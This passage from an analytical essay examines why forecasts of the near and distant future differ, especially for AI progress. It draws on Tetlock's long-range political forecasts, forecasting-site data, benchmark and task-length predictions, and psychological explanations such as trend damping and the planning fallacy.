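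The choice of forecasters also affects the results, because the best-remembered futurists are those who were spectacularly right or wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, therefore asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he chose these writers because they had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably thought carefully about their predictions, but clearly weren't famous for being right.

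Karnofsky thinks these forecasters did about as well as one might expect a reasonably thoughtful person to do at something they had tried. He also thinks the main predictions about transformative AI are better bets than theirs were. By contrast, according to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu examined past predictions in detail and found the record of futurists quite bad, which he considers evidence against relying on present-day forecasts of the distant future.

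Some of the scores are also debatable. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A commenter on Karnofsky's article pointed out that Arb marked this as incorrect, although astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969. The score depends on whether "space travel" means a few government missions or something that ordinary people do. A count of right and wrong predictions also doesn't show whether the wrong ones expected too much or too little.

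*Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impressions from reading old predictions and histories of invention. In this account, futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible but often expected it too soon, while educated opinion in general massively underestimated what would become possible. If these impressions are right, the direction of forecasting error depends on who is forecasting as well as on the time horizon.

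### The same forecasters at three horizons

The closest thing to a controlled test is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The same people had judged the same countries over 5, 10 and 25 years, so neither the forecasters nor the subject changed with the horizon.

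Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 border changes, whether by a region's secession or by war or negotiation between states. Some participants had specialised in the subject professionally, and the others were highly educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of the answers were zero.

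The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is the score for giving every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates that changed.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
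| **Borders** | | | |
| Share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasting errors grew with the time horizon for both nuclear weapons and borders, and Tetlock and colleagues estimate that they grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders.

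Part of the growth in error comes from how the Brier score works. When few countries change, someone who knows nothing about individual countries can score well by giving every country a near-zero chance of change. As more countries change, that person's score gets worse. Between 5 and 25 years, the baseline's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects. The nuclear specialists' error rose by only 0.03, so their advantage over the baseline grew from nothing at 5 years to half the baseline's error at 25. On borders, everyone's error rose by 0.09, so their advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.03 to 0.02.

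The probabilities show the same contrast. At 5 years, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 58% to developments that happened and 3% to those that didn't. At 25 years, they gave 72% and 9%, so they still distinguished the two groups well. For borders, non-specialists gave averages of 37% and 4% at 5 years, and 41% and 14% at 25 years.

But the nuclear result is less of a test of distant forecasting than it seems, because a forecast for the next 25 years includes the next ten. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, changed status. Since forecasters judged some of these countries in both forecast years, they count as five changes at the 25-year horizon, four of which happened within ten years. The fifth was North Korea's test, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts. The specialists also deserve credit for correctly expecting many countries to stay non-nuclear for 25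 years, though some, such as Sweden, were easy to rule out.

The border forecasts are a better test of the later years because four of the nine changes came more than ten years after the forecasts. Non-specialists had given these later changes an average chance of at most about 35% at the 25-year horizon. This limit follows from the averages and from the rule that a forecaster's 25-year probability can't be lower than their 10-year one. Accuracy fell most on the subject where more of the events happened late, so the difference between the subjects may partly reflect when events happened rather than how predictable each subject is.

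Tetlock and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists know much less about what makes borders move. The nuclear specialists kept their advantage even when the comparison included only the three countries that went nuclear, which Tetlock and colleagues take as evidence that they did more than dismiss obvious non-candidates. The sample is small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance.

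### Direction, and how risk adds up

The study records whether forecasts were too high or too low at each horizon. On nuclear weapons, the average forecast was 2 percentage points too high at 5 years, about right at 10 and 6 points too high at 25. On borders, it was too low by 3, 1 and 3 points at the same horizons. Under Amara's law, forecasts would be too high at 5 years and too low at 25, but neither subject shows that pattern. Political forecasts can only show whether people make the same mistake outside technology.

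Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's distant forecasts followed from their near ones. If a country has a 20% chance of changing in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. People whose five-year forecast was 10% or more usually gave lower long-range figures than this calculation does. Nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the calculated figures.

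One explanation is that people start from their first number and don't raise it enough. Another is that the forecasters expected the risk to fall after the first few years, which would be reasonable for a crisis that would soon end. Tetlock and colleagues think the second explanation doesn't fit the period from 1997 to 2022, but nobody asked the forecasters what they assumed about later years.

In 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

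| Average chance | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-specialists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists scored better at both horizons that have passed. But the two groups nearly agree about 2047 and 2097, so knowing who was more accurate doesn't help anyone choose between their distant forecasts. The specialists' good score also depends on a single outcome. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse than the non-specialists', at 0.85 against 0.73.

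These forecasts were a sideline of a much larger project, which Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). People often cite that project as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found smaller differences than he had expected. The typical gap between experts' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Experts did only slightly worse at the longer horizon, mainly because they weren't very accurate at the shorter one. These scores measure the size of errors but not their direction.

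### Forecasting websites and question length

Websites where people record forecasts have far more data, but mostly on short-range forecasts. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed about 47,500 predictions on PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Of these, 1,369 were made more than five years ahead.

| Time from forecast to resolution | Average Brier score |
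|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that people forecast better at five years than at one. The likely explanation is that long questions are about different things. Suppose a site has one question about a close election next year and another about an unlikely disaster within five years, and forecasters earn these scores:

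| | One month ahead | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close election | 0.20 | 0.24 | |
| Unlikely disaster | | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

On each question, the forecasts made further ahead are worse, but the average improves with distance because only the easy question has forecasts from five years ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Dillon thinks it is a very plausible explanation for the PredictionBook scores, and cites another analysis that found evidence of it in the same data.

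On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for its questions, the raw scores show the opposite pattern. The community's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year ahead and about 0.17 for longer ones. Distance may make forecasting harder, but the mix of questions could explain the difference just as easily. Metaculus also had very little long-range data. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted only eight questions with a scorable forecast from five years before resolution.

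Dillon found that events happened less often than people forecast on both sites, and that the gap was wider at longer range. Dillon also fitted formulas to the PredictionBook data, and treats them as a rough guide. According to these formulas, a forecast of 50% corresponded to an actual chance of about 45% at less than a year but only 32% at more than five years. If the pattern is real, people expect too much to happen in the long run, which is the opposite of Amara's law about technology.

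Dillon measured the horizon as the time from forecast to resolution, which may have produced some of this pattern, because a question with a deadline can resolve early only as "yes". Suppose a perfect forecaster gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within six years. Fifty happen, spread evenly over the period, so about eight happen in the sixth year. The questions that take more than five years to resolve are the ones about those eight events and the fifty that never happen. Only 14% of that group happened, so the forecaster's 50% looks far too high at long range even though it was correct. The sites also have questions about fixed dates, which don't have this problem, so it is hard to say how much of Dillon's result this effect explains.

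Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same questions, but few last long. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, most forecasts were one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reports that about a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This measure doesn't show the direction of errors, and no one knows how far beyond a year the superforecasters' advantage would last.

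A newer project, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), was designed to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the question type. It continually generates questions from public data automatically, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will have risen by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each identically worded question for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Each answer is scored on its fixed date, so an early "yes" can't shorten the horizon. The outcomes will show the size and direction of the errors at each horizon. The first three-year answers are due in 2027, and the first ten-year answers in 2034.

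## Explanations for the difference, tested against the six cases

The errors in the six cases differ in direction. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low. The predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s and 1960s were far too early, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture only two years ahead. An explanation that fits one of these errors may not explain another, and some popular explanations of Amara's law account for only the short-term overestimate or only the long-term underestimate.

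### Misjudged compounding

Many people picture growth as a straight line, a tendency psychologists call exponential-growth bias. When something doubles at regular intervals, a straight-line forecast falls further behind it every year.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run in the second half of March 2020, when the number of US cases was doubling about every three days. In one, Americans guessed how many known cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses lay close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

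This is the pattern Amara's law describes, on a small scale, but the participants were estimating the recent past and had some idea of the level from the news. A line at about the right height but with too gentle a slope will start above a rising curve and end below it. A forecaster, by contrast, knows only the starting level.

In another of the experiments, participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. The number would double five times in that period, multiplying by 32. Participants who first estimated it at four intermediate dates, three days apart, gave final answers 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. So even people who know the doubling time often fail to apply it repeatedly.

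*Intuition and exponential growth* illustrates the bias with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. The last square alone would need more than nine quintillion grains. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the bias even in people with more mathematical training and in people rewarded for accurate answers. The bias also affects expectations over long periods. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line for 40 years. At 5% interest, $1,000 would grow to $3,000 in a straight line, but with compounding it grows to about $7,040.

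To see when this bias produces Amara's law, suppose a quantity is 1 today and doubles every two years. One forecaster expects it to rise by 1 a year. Another notices that it rose from 0.5 to 1 over the past two years and expects it to keep rising by 0.25 a year.

| Year | Actual | Forecast of +1 a year | Forecast of +0.25 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
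| 10 | 32 | 11 | 3.5 |

The forecaster who expects +1 a year is too high for a little over five years and too low from then on, which fits Amara's law. The forecaster who expects +0.25 a year is too low from the start. The quantity's level after t years is 2^(t/2), which initially rises at a rate of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 a year. Any straight-line forecast that rises more slowly than that is too low at every horizon.

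A forecaster who extends the recent past in a straight line will always underestimate a compounding quantity, because it was growing more slowly in the past. Exponential-growth bias alone therefore explains only underestimates. The early overestimates in Amara's law must come from something else that makes the first guess too steep, such as enthusiasm or a failure to foresee delays.

Recent benchmark forecasts resemble the +0.25 line, and Todd described the same habit of adding percentage points to low scores. But many of the misses happened too quickly for compounding to matter much. After one year, the low forecast in the example is 1.25 and the actual quantity is 1.41, an error of about 12%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in the 2021 contest expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1% within a year. It reached 67.5%, so they predicted little more than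 half of the gain.

Whether extrapolating in a straight line is a mistake also depends on the unit of measurement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the trend is about 0.55 units a year. Its simple extrapolation continues that line for the next three years, adding 1.65 units. But on a single benchmark, growth has to stop at the maximum score. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average score that its tasks appear to allow.

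The panel's forecasts of task length are a better test, since task length has been doubling regularly. The experts expected it to rise by 1.9 hours in about eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4. Adding 1.9 hours every eight months would bring it to eight hours around August 2028. The experts' median was 2030, so they expected slower progress than even a straight line implies, and misjudged compounding can't be the whole reason. (The superforecasters' median, 2028, is about where a straight line leads.)

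The early predictions of human-level AI contradict this explanation, because they overestimated progress over ten to fifty years. The political forecasts don't fit it either. If the yearly risk is constant, the cumulative probability rises more slowly over time, so straight-line thinking would make long-range probabilities too high. For example, a 20% chance in five years would become 100% in 25 years instead of 67%. But Tetlock's participants usually gave long-range probabilities lower than a constant risk implies.

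### Delay between capability and use

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

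Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to the electrification of factories. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, electric motors date from the 1880s but did not raise factory productivity until the 1920s, because the factories had to change first. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

They separate three stages, which Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On this view, most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and rapid invention is weak evidence of how fast diffusion will be.

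Productivity may even fall at first, a pattern that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. The other 95 make everything the firm sells, so measured output per worker drops by 5%, even though the redesign is a valuable investment. If the redesign later makes everyone 20% more productive, output per worker rises well above its old level. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the technology had failed.

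If this explanation is right, people should overestimate a technology's near-term impact but not necessarily its near-term capability. It accounts for the second half of Amara's law only if people also mistake the slow start for the technology's permanent pace and so underestimate its later impact.

The tournament forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture fit the first half, because both technologies spread only as fast as companies can finance and build plants. The panel's economic forecasts assume a similar delay, and the lack of a large effect on output or employment so far supports them. Slow adoption can't explain the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, because the capability was missing.

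The main counterexample is the revenue of the leading AI companies, which in 2025 grew much faster than even the respondents to the AI Digest survey expected. Patel has remarked that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks most of the survey results support this but points out that revenue grew faster than either group would have expected.

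But fast sales don't show that organisations have changed how they work. Factory owners could buy motors long before they rebuilt their factories. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at $100 billion a year in July 2026, was also less than a thousandth of world output. The evidence from inside AI companies is mixed too. *The work now within reach* reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in August 2026. That is very fast adoption, but the figure doesn't measure the value of the agents' work, and few organisations are better placed to use them.

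Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can complete are also much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general capability index, and critics object that the index may be unsuitable and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If even part of the gap is real, some apparently slow adoption is due to limits in AI capability that benchmarks don't measure and that reorganising a firm would not fix.

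*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow transition and a much faster one could look the same in their early years. Adoption delay is therefore well supported as an explanation for the first few years, but much less so as a reason to expect a forty-year delay.

### Psychological distance and the planning fallacy

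Construal level theory, from social psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about distant things than near ones. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

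The theory suggests that people imagining AI next year will think of software faults, budgets and regulators, while those imagining AI in 2050 will picture the finished technology. Near forecasts should then be too cautious and distant ones too confident, which is the opposite of Amara's law.

The evidence for the theory has weakened considerably. Its supporters have published hundreds of experiments, and a large review in 2015 found a medium-sized effect. A reanalysis of the same data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, put the direct effect of distance on abstract thinking near zero. Calderon and colleagues then repeated four tests with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The test of distance in time had 2,941 participants and repeated a 1998 experiment on whether people describe an action by its purpose or its mechanics. For example, participants could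 describe locking a door as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock.

The original experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations in how abstractly people thought about the near and the distant future. The new one found 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. With a difference of 0.92, a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than one thinking about the near future about 74% of the time. With 0.08, the figure is 52%, and with no difference it would be 50%.

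A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failed replication to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that found an effect of distance in time. The question remains open, but a theory whose central effect is this hard to reproduce is a poor basis for explaining differences of decades. The replication tested only how abstractly people think, so any effect on their forecasts would need separate evidence.

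The AI cases provide little evidence that people switch to a different way of thinking somewhere between the near and distant future. If they did, the implied yearly chance of advanced AI should change noticeably at that point, but in the averaged survey answers it stays almost constant. The best candidate for such evidence is the tournament's odd result that "transformative AI" by 2070 seemed more likely than very fast economic growth by 2100, but a vivid phrase can make an outcome seem more likely at any distance.

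The evidence for the planning fallacy is stronger. This is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people make this mistake about their own work but not about other people's. They base their predictions on a plan for the work and pay too little attention to past experience. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports results for 37 psychology students finishing a thesis. They expected to need 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

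*Backward planning* reports that other researchers have found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce an earlier finding that students overcame the bias by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam.

Since the fallacy concerns a person's own work, it should affect people building AI more than people watching. That fits the old predictions, in which researchers trying to build general AI gave dates 10 to 25 years away about twice as often as other AI researchers did. It also fits Todd's view of company leaders, whose "six months" he would read as six to eighteen months. The students' work took 1.6 times as long as they expected, which is within that range, but Simon's chess prediction took four times as long as he expected to come true. Surveys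 and panels mostly ask people about work that others will do, so it is unclear how the fallacy would affect their answers.

The planning fallacy doesn't explain why near and distant expectations differ, though. If every project takes 1.6 times as long as its builders expect, a one-year forecast is about seven months too early and a twenty-year forecast is twelve years too early, which is the same error in proportion.

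### Different questions at different horizons

Questions about AI's near future are usually about a score on a benchmark, while those about its distant future are usually about a threshold such as AGI. This difference in the questions may explain part of the difference in expectations.

A vague threshold alone can spread a forecast over decades. Suppose a forecaster knows that AI will do most office work in 2030, most research in 2036 and most physical work in 2055, but thinks each is equally likely to be what judges will count as AGI. The forecast then gives a one in three chance of AGI by 2030 and certainty only by 2055. This spread looks like uncertainty about technology, but it comes entirely from uncertainty about what will count as AGI.

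The researcher surveys show how large such effects can be when the horizon stays the same. Groups chosen at random gave median dates 69 years apart for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation. No estimate of the effect of the horizon itself is nearly as large.

The subject of a question also matters. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that the scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents. Its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Both sets of forecasts had the same author and horizon, so distance in time can't explain the difference in accuracy.

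Measured quantities are also easier to forecast than breakthroughs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, observed that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Forecasters can use this kind of regularity to predict next year's benchmark score, but they can use it to predict AGI only if they know what level of the measured quantity amounts to AGI. The early researchers wrongly thought champion-level chess was such a level.

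Wording has a less consistent effect. Asking for a year instead of a probability halved the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence, but it made little difference in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI might have experiences of its own. AI researchers asked for the chance of this by 2034 gave a median of 25%, and others asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave 2050. If the yearly chance is constant from 2024, a 25% chance by 2034 implies a 50% chance by about 2048, close to the second group's answer.

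Asking different questions about the near and distant future explains much of the difference in expectations, but it can't explain the slowdown in the panel's forecasts of task length, which used the same measure throughout.

### Incentives and selection

A company head who predicts a breakthrough within a year may attract investors, staff and press attention. A researcher who predicts a breakthrough in twenty years makes the field sound important and may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Someone who thinks the breakthrough is impossible has little reason to publish a date. Public predictions can therefore be too early even if the average opinion in the field is sensible.

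The effect seems large for human-level AI, since AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates about a decade later than public predictions did. For technology in general, however, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts put events too early about as often as too late, so we can't assume that forecasters always gain from optimism.

People who collect predictions also select which ones to include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it considers the loudest public claims, which are likely to be unusually bold. By September 2026, it had marked four of the five settled claims as wrong, including Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code and Altman's about agents joining the workforce, although both were at least partly right.

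The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that failed or remain open, so it can't show how often predictions succeed. It also includes the forecast of human-level AI in three to eight years that Minsky denied making.

Incentives are difficult to separate from knowledge because company heads gain from bold claims but also see models months before the public does. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, while most people with less to gain expected too little. Their claims about coding, which they can observe in their own offices, have been more accurate than Musk's claim about AI smarter than any person. Inside knowledge would produce this pattern, but a handful of claims isn't enough to prove that it did.

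Incentives also fail to explain the results of the tournament and the panel. Both rewarded accuracy, and neither gave participants an obvious reason to be too pessimistic about AI, yet participants in both underestimated near-term progress. For distant forecasts, however, the tournament's organisers could reward only agreement with other participants. That may have kept each group close to its own consensus, but it doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed.

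### Expecting a fast trend to slow

Forecasters who see unusually fast growth often expect it to slow to a more familiar rate. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) studied this in three experiments. Participants saw a graph of 50 past values, described as a company's sales or profits, and estimated the next eight. Their forecasts fell below the trend line when the upward trend was steep and above it when the trend was shallow. The gap widened from the first forecast to the eighth.

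People's forecasts were too low on steep trends but not on shallow ones, so they weren't simply starting from the last value and adjusting too little. In the second experiment, which paid participants for accuracy, people gave steeper forecasts for the same line when the other lines they had seen were steeper. In the third, each person saw only one graph, so no other lines could influence the forecast, but people still flattened steep trends. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people carry expectations about normal growth from everyday life. People rely on these expectations more when the data are noisy.

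This habit is often sensible. Populations, tumours and the use of new technologies typically grow quickly and then level off. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) used 1,001 real data series to test a method that gradually flattens a trend. The method was more accurate than continuing the trend in a straight line, especially for forecasts far ahead, and a later comparison on 3,003 series had the same result.

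Recent AI forecasters have described doing this themselves. In January, Cotra forecast that by December AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains the reasoning behind that figure. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours. Growth seemed to have sped up recently, but Cotra wasn't sure, and so raised the figure only to 24. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra's guess for the end of the year rose to more than 100. The 12-hour measurement was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Harvey and Reimers found that people flatten trends most when the data are noisy.

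A compromise between an old trend and a new one looks harmless over a short period. Suppose task length used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, and a forecaster expects a growth rate halfway between the two. The table shows task length as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years ahead | Old trend | New trend | Halfway forecast | Halfway forecast as a share of the new trend |
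|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 5.1 | 64% |
| 3 | 35 | 512 | 134 | 26% |
| 5 | 380 | 32,768 | 3,530 | 11% |

If the new trend continues, the cautious halfway forecast is too low by about a third after one year and by a factor of nine after five. If growth returns to the old rate, it is too high by the same factor.

The tournament and the panel fit this explanation well. Tournament participants wrote that training costs would flatten out and that fast growth usually falls back. The panel's experts forecast growth that would eventually be even slower than the older rate. Their 2026 forecast was already close to the long-run trend, and their date for eight-hour tasks implied much slower growth after that. They must have expected task length to start levelling off, as most growth eventually does.

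Researchers in the 1950s expected early successes to continue until machines matched people, which is the opposite of flattening a trend. The computing forecasts that Albright scored did well because old trends in cost and power continued for decades. Flattening a trend works well on average but badly in fields where growth persists.

Forecasters can't use the rule to determine which kind of field AI is. Sarma and colleagues note that some AI trends have held while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude, and that separate trends can corroborate one another. They also warn that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Trend extrapolation has lately been more accurate than forecasts that AI would slow, but that will reverse if the trend bends, so a few years of accurate extrapolation are weak evidence about 2040.

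### Uncertainty that widens with time

All the explanations so far involve a mistake, a delay or a difference in what people are asked. Even without these, a person would still have different outlooks on the near and distant future, because uncertainty accumulates over time.

The previous table also shows this. A forecaster who doesn't know whether task length will double every four months or every seven would expect it to grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 after one year and 380 to 32,768 after five. The highest figure is 2.4 times the lowest after one year and 86 times the lowest after five. Uncertainty about dates also grows, but less sharply. One doubling will take four to seven months, and ten will take 40 to 70.

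A constant yearly hazard is also enough to make an event unlikely soon and likely eventually.

If honest uncertainty explains the difference, forecasts should get wider with distance, errors on unrelated subjects should fall in both directions, revisions should be hard to predict, and answers to linked questions should be consistent. The cases clearly show the first. In the 2012–13 poll, for example, the groups' dates for a 90% chance of human-level machines were much further apart than their dates for a 10% chance. The panel's AGI forecast also implies a yearly chance of 2% to 3% for most of a century, with no sign that the panel treats the distant future differently.

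Forecasting errors across subjects have included both overestimates and underestimates, but recent errors about AI capability were mostly underestimates. These are weaker evidence against honest uncertainty than the same number of independent errors would be, because one surprise about AI can produce errors on many related benchmarks at once.

Large revisions are ambiguous for the same reason. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062, and that by February 2026 it was 2033. A well-informed forecaster can make one big revision after a surprise, but honest revisions shouldn't all move the date in the same direction. The Metaculus date and Lifland's have each moved both earlier and later, which is some evidence of honest revision.

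Inconsistent answers are harder to explain this way. Uncertainty can't explain why forecasters gave fast growth by 2070 a higher probability than fast growth by 2100, or why they expected machines that can do every task decades before machines that can do every job. Honest uncertainty explains the general shape of the forecasts, but other causes must have shifted the dates.

### The explanations compared

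In the table, "yes" means the explanation fits most of the relevant results, "partly" means it fits some of them, and "no" means the results contradict it. A dash means the case doesn't test the explanation. The planning fallacy has its own row because the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for psychological distance.

| Explanation | Researcher surveys | 2022 tournament | Monthly panel | People who expect rapid progress | Predictions since the 1950s | Other technology and politics |
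|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged compounding | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Delay in use | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Psychological distance | No | Partly | No | – | Partly | – |
| Planning fallacy | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different questions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentives and selection | – | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
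| Expecting trends to slow | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Widening uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Near and distant outlooks *look* so different mainly because uncertainty widens over time and because the outlooks answer different questions. Together, these explanations account for small yearly chances that add up to even odds, for long tails, and for dates that move by decades when a definition changes. Neither requires people to have different attitudes to the near and distant future.

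The errors have other causes, and these have changed over time. The planning fallacy and the selection of bold claims fit the early predictions best, since the people building AI expected too much and the optimists were the ones who published. Forecasters in the 2020s knew that history and tended to expect fast progress to slow. That tendency fits their underestimates of benchmark scores better than any other explanation in the table. Adoption delay explains why some of the same forecasters were about right on employment and output but wrong on mathematics and code.

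Misjudged compounding deserves less credit as an explanation than it usually gets, at least for AI. It is hard to tell apart from an expectation that growth will slow, because both make forecasts of a steep trend too low. An experiment could separate them by having a random half of the panel work out each doubling of task length before forecasting, as Lammers and colleagues had their participants do with coronavirus cases. If that half then gave a much earlier date for eight-hour tasks than the other half, misjudged compounding would explain the low forecasts. If its date stayed near 2030, the explanation would be that the experts expected progress to slow.
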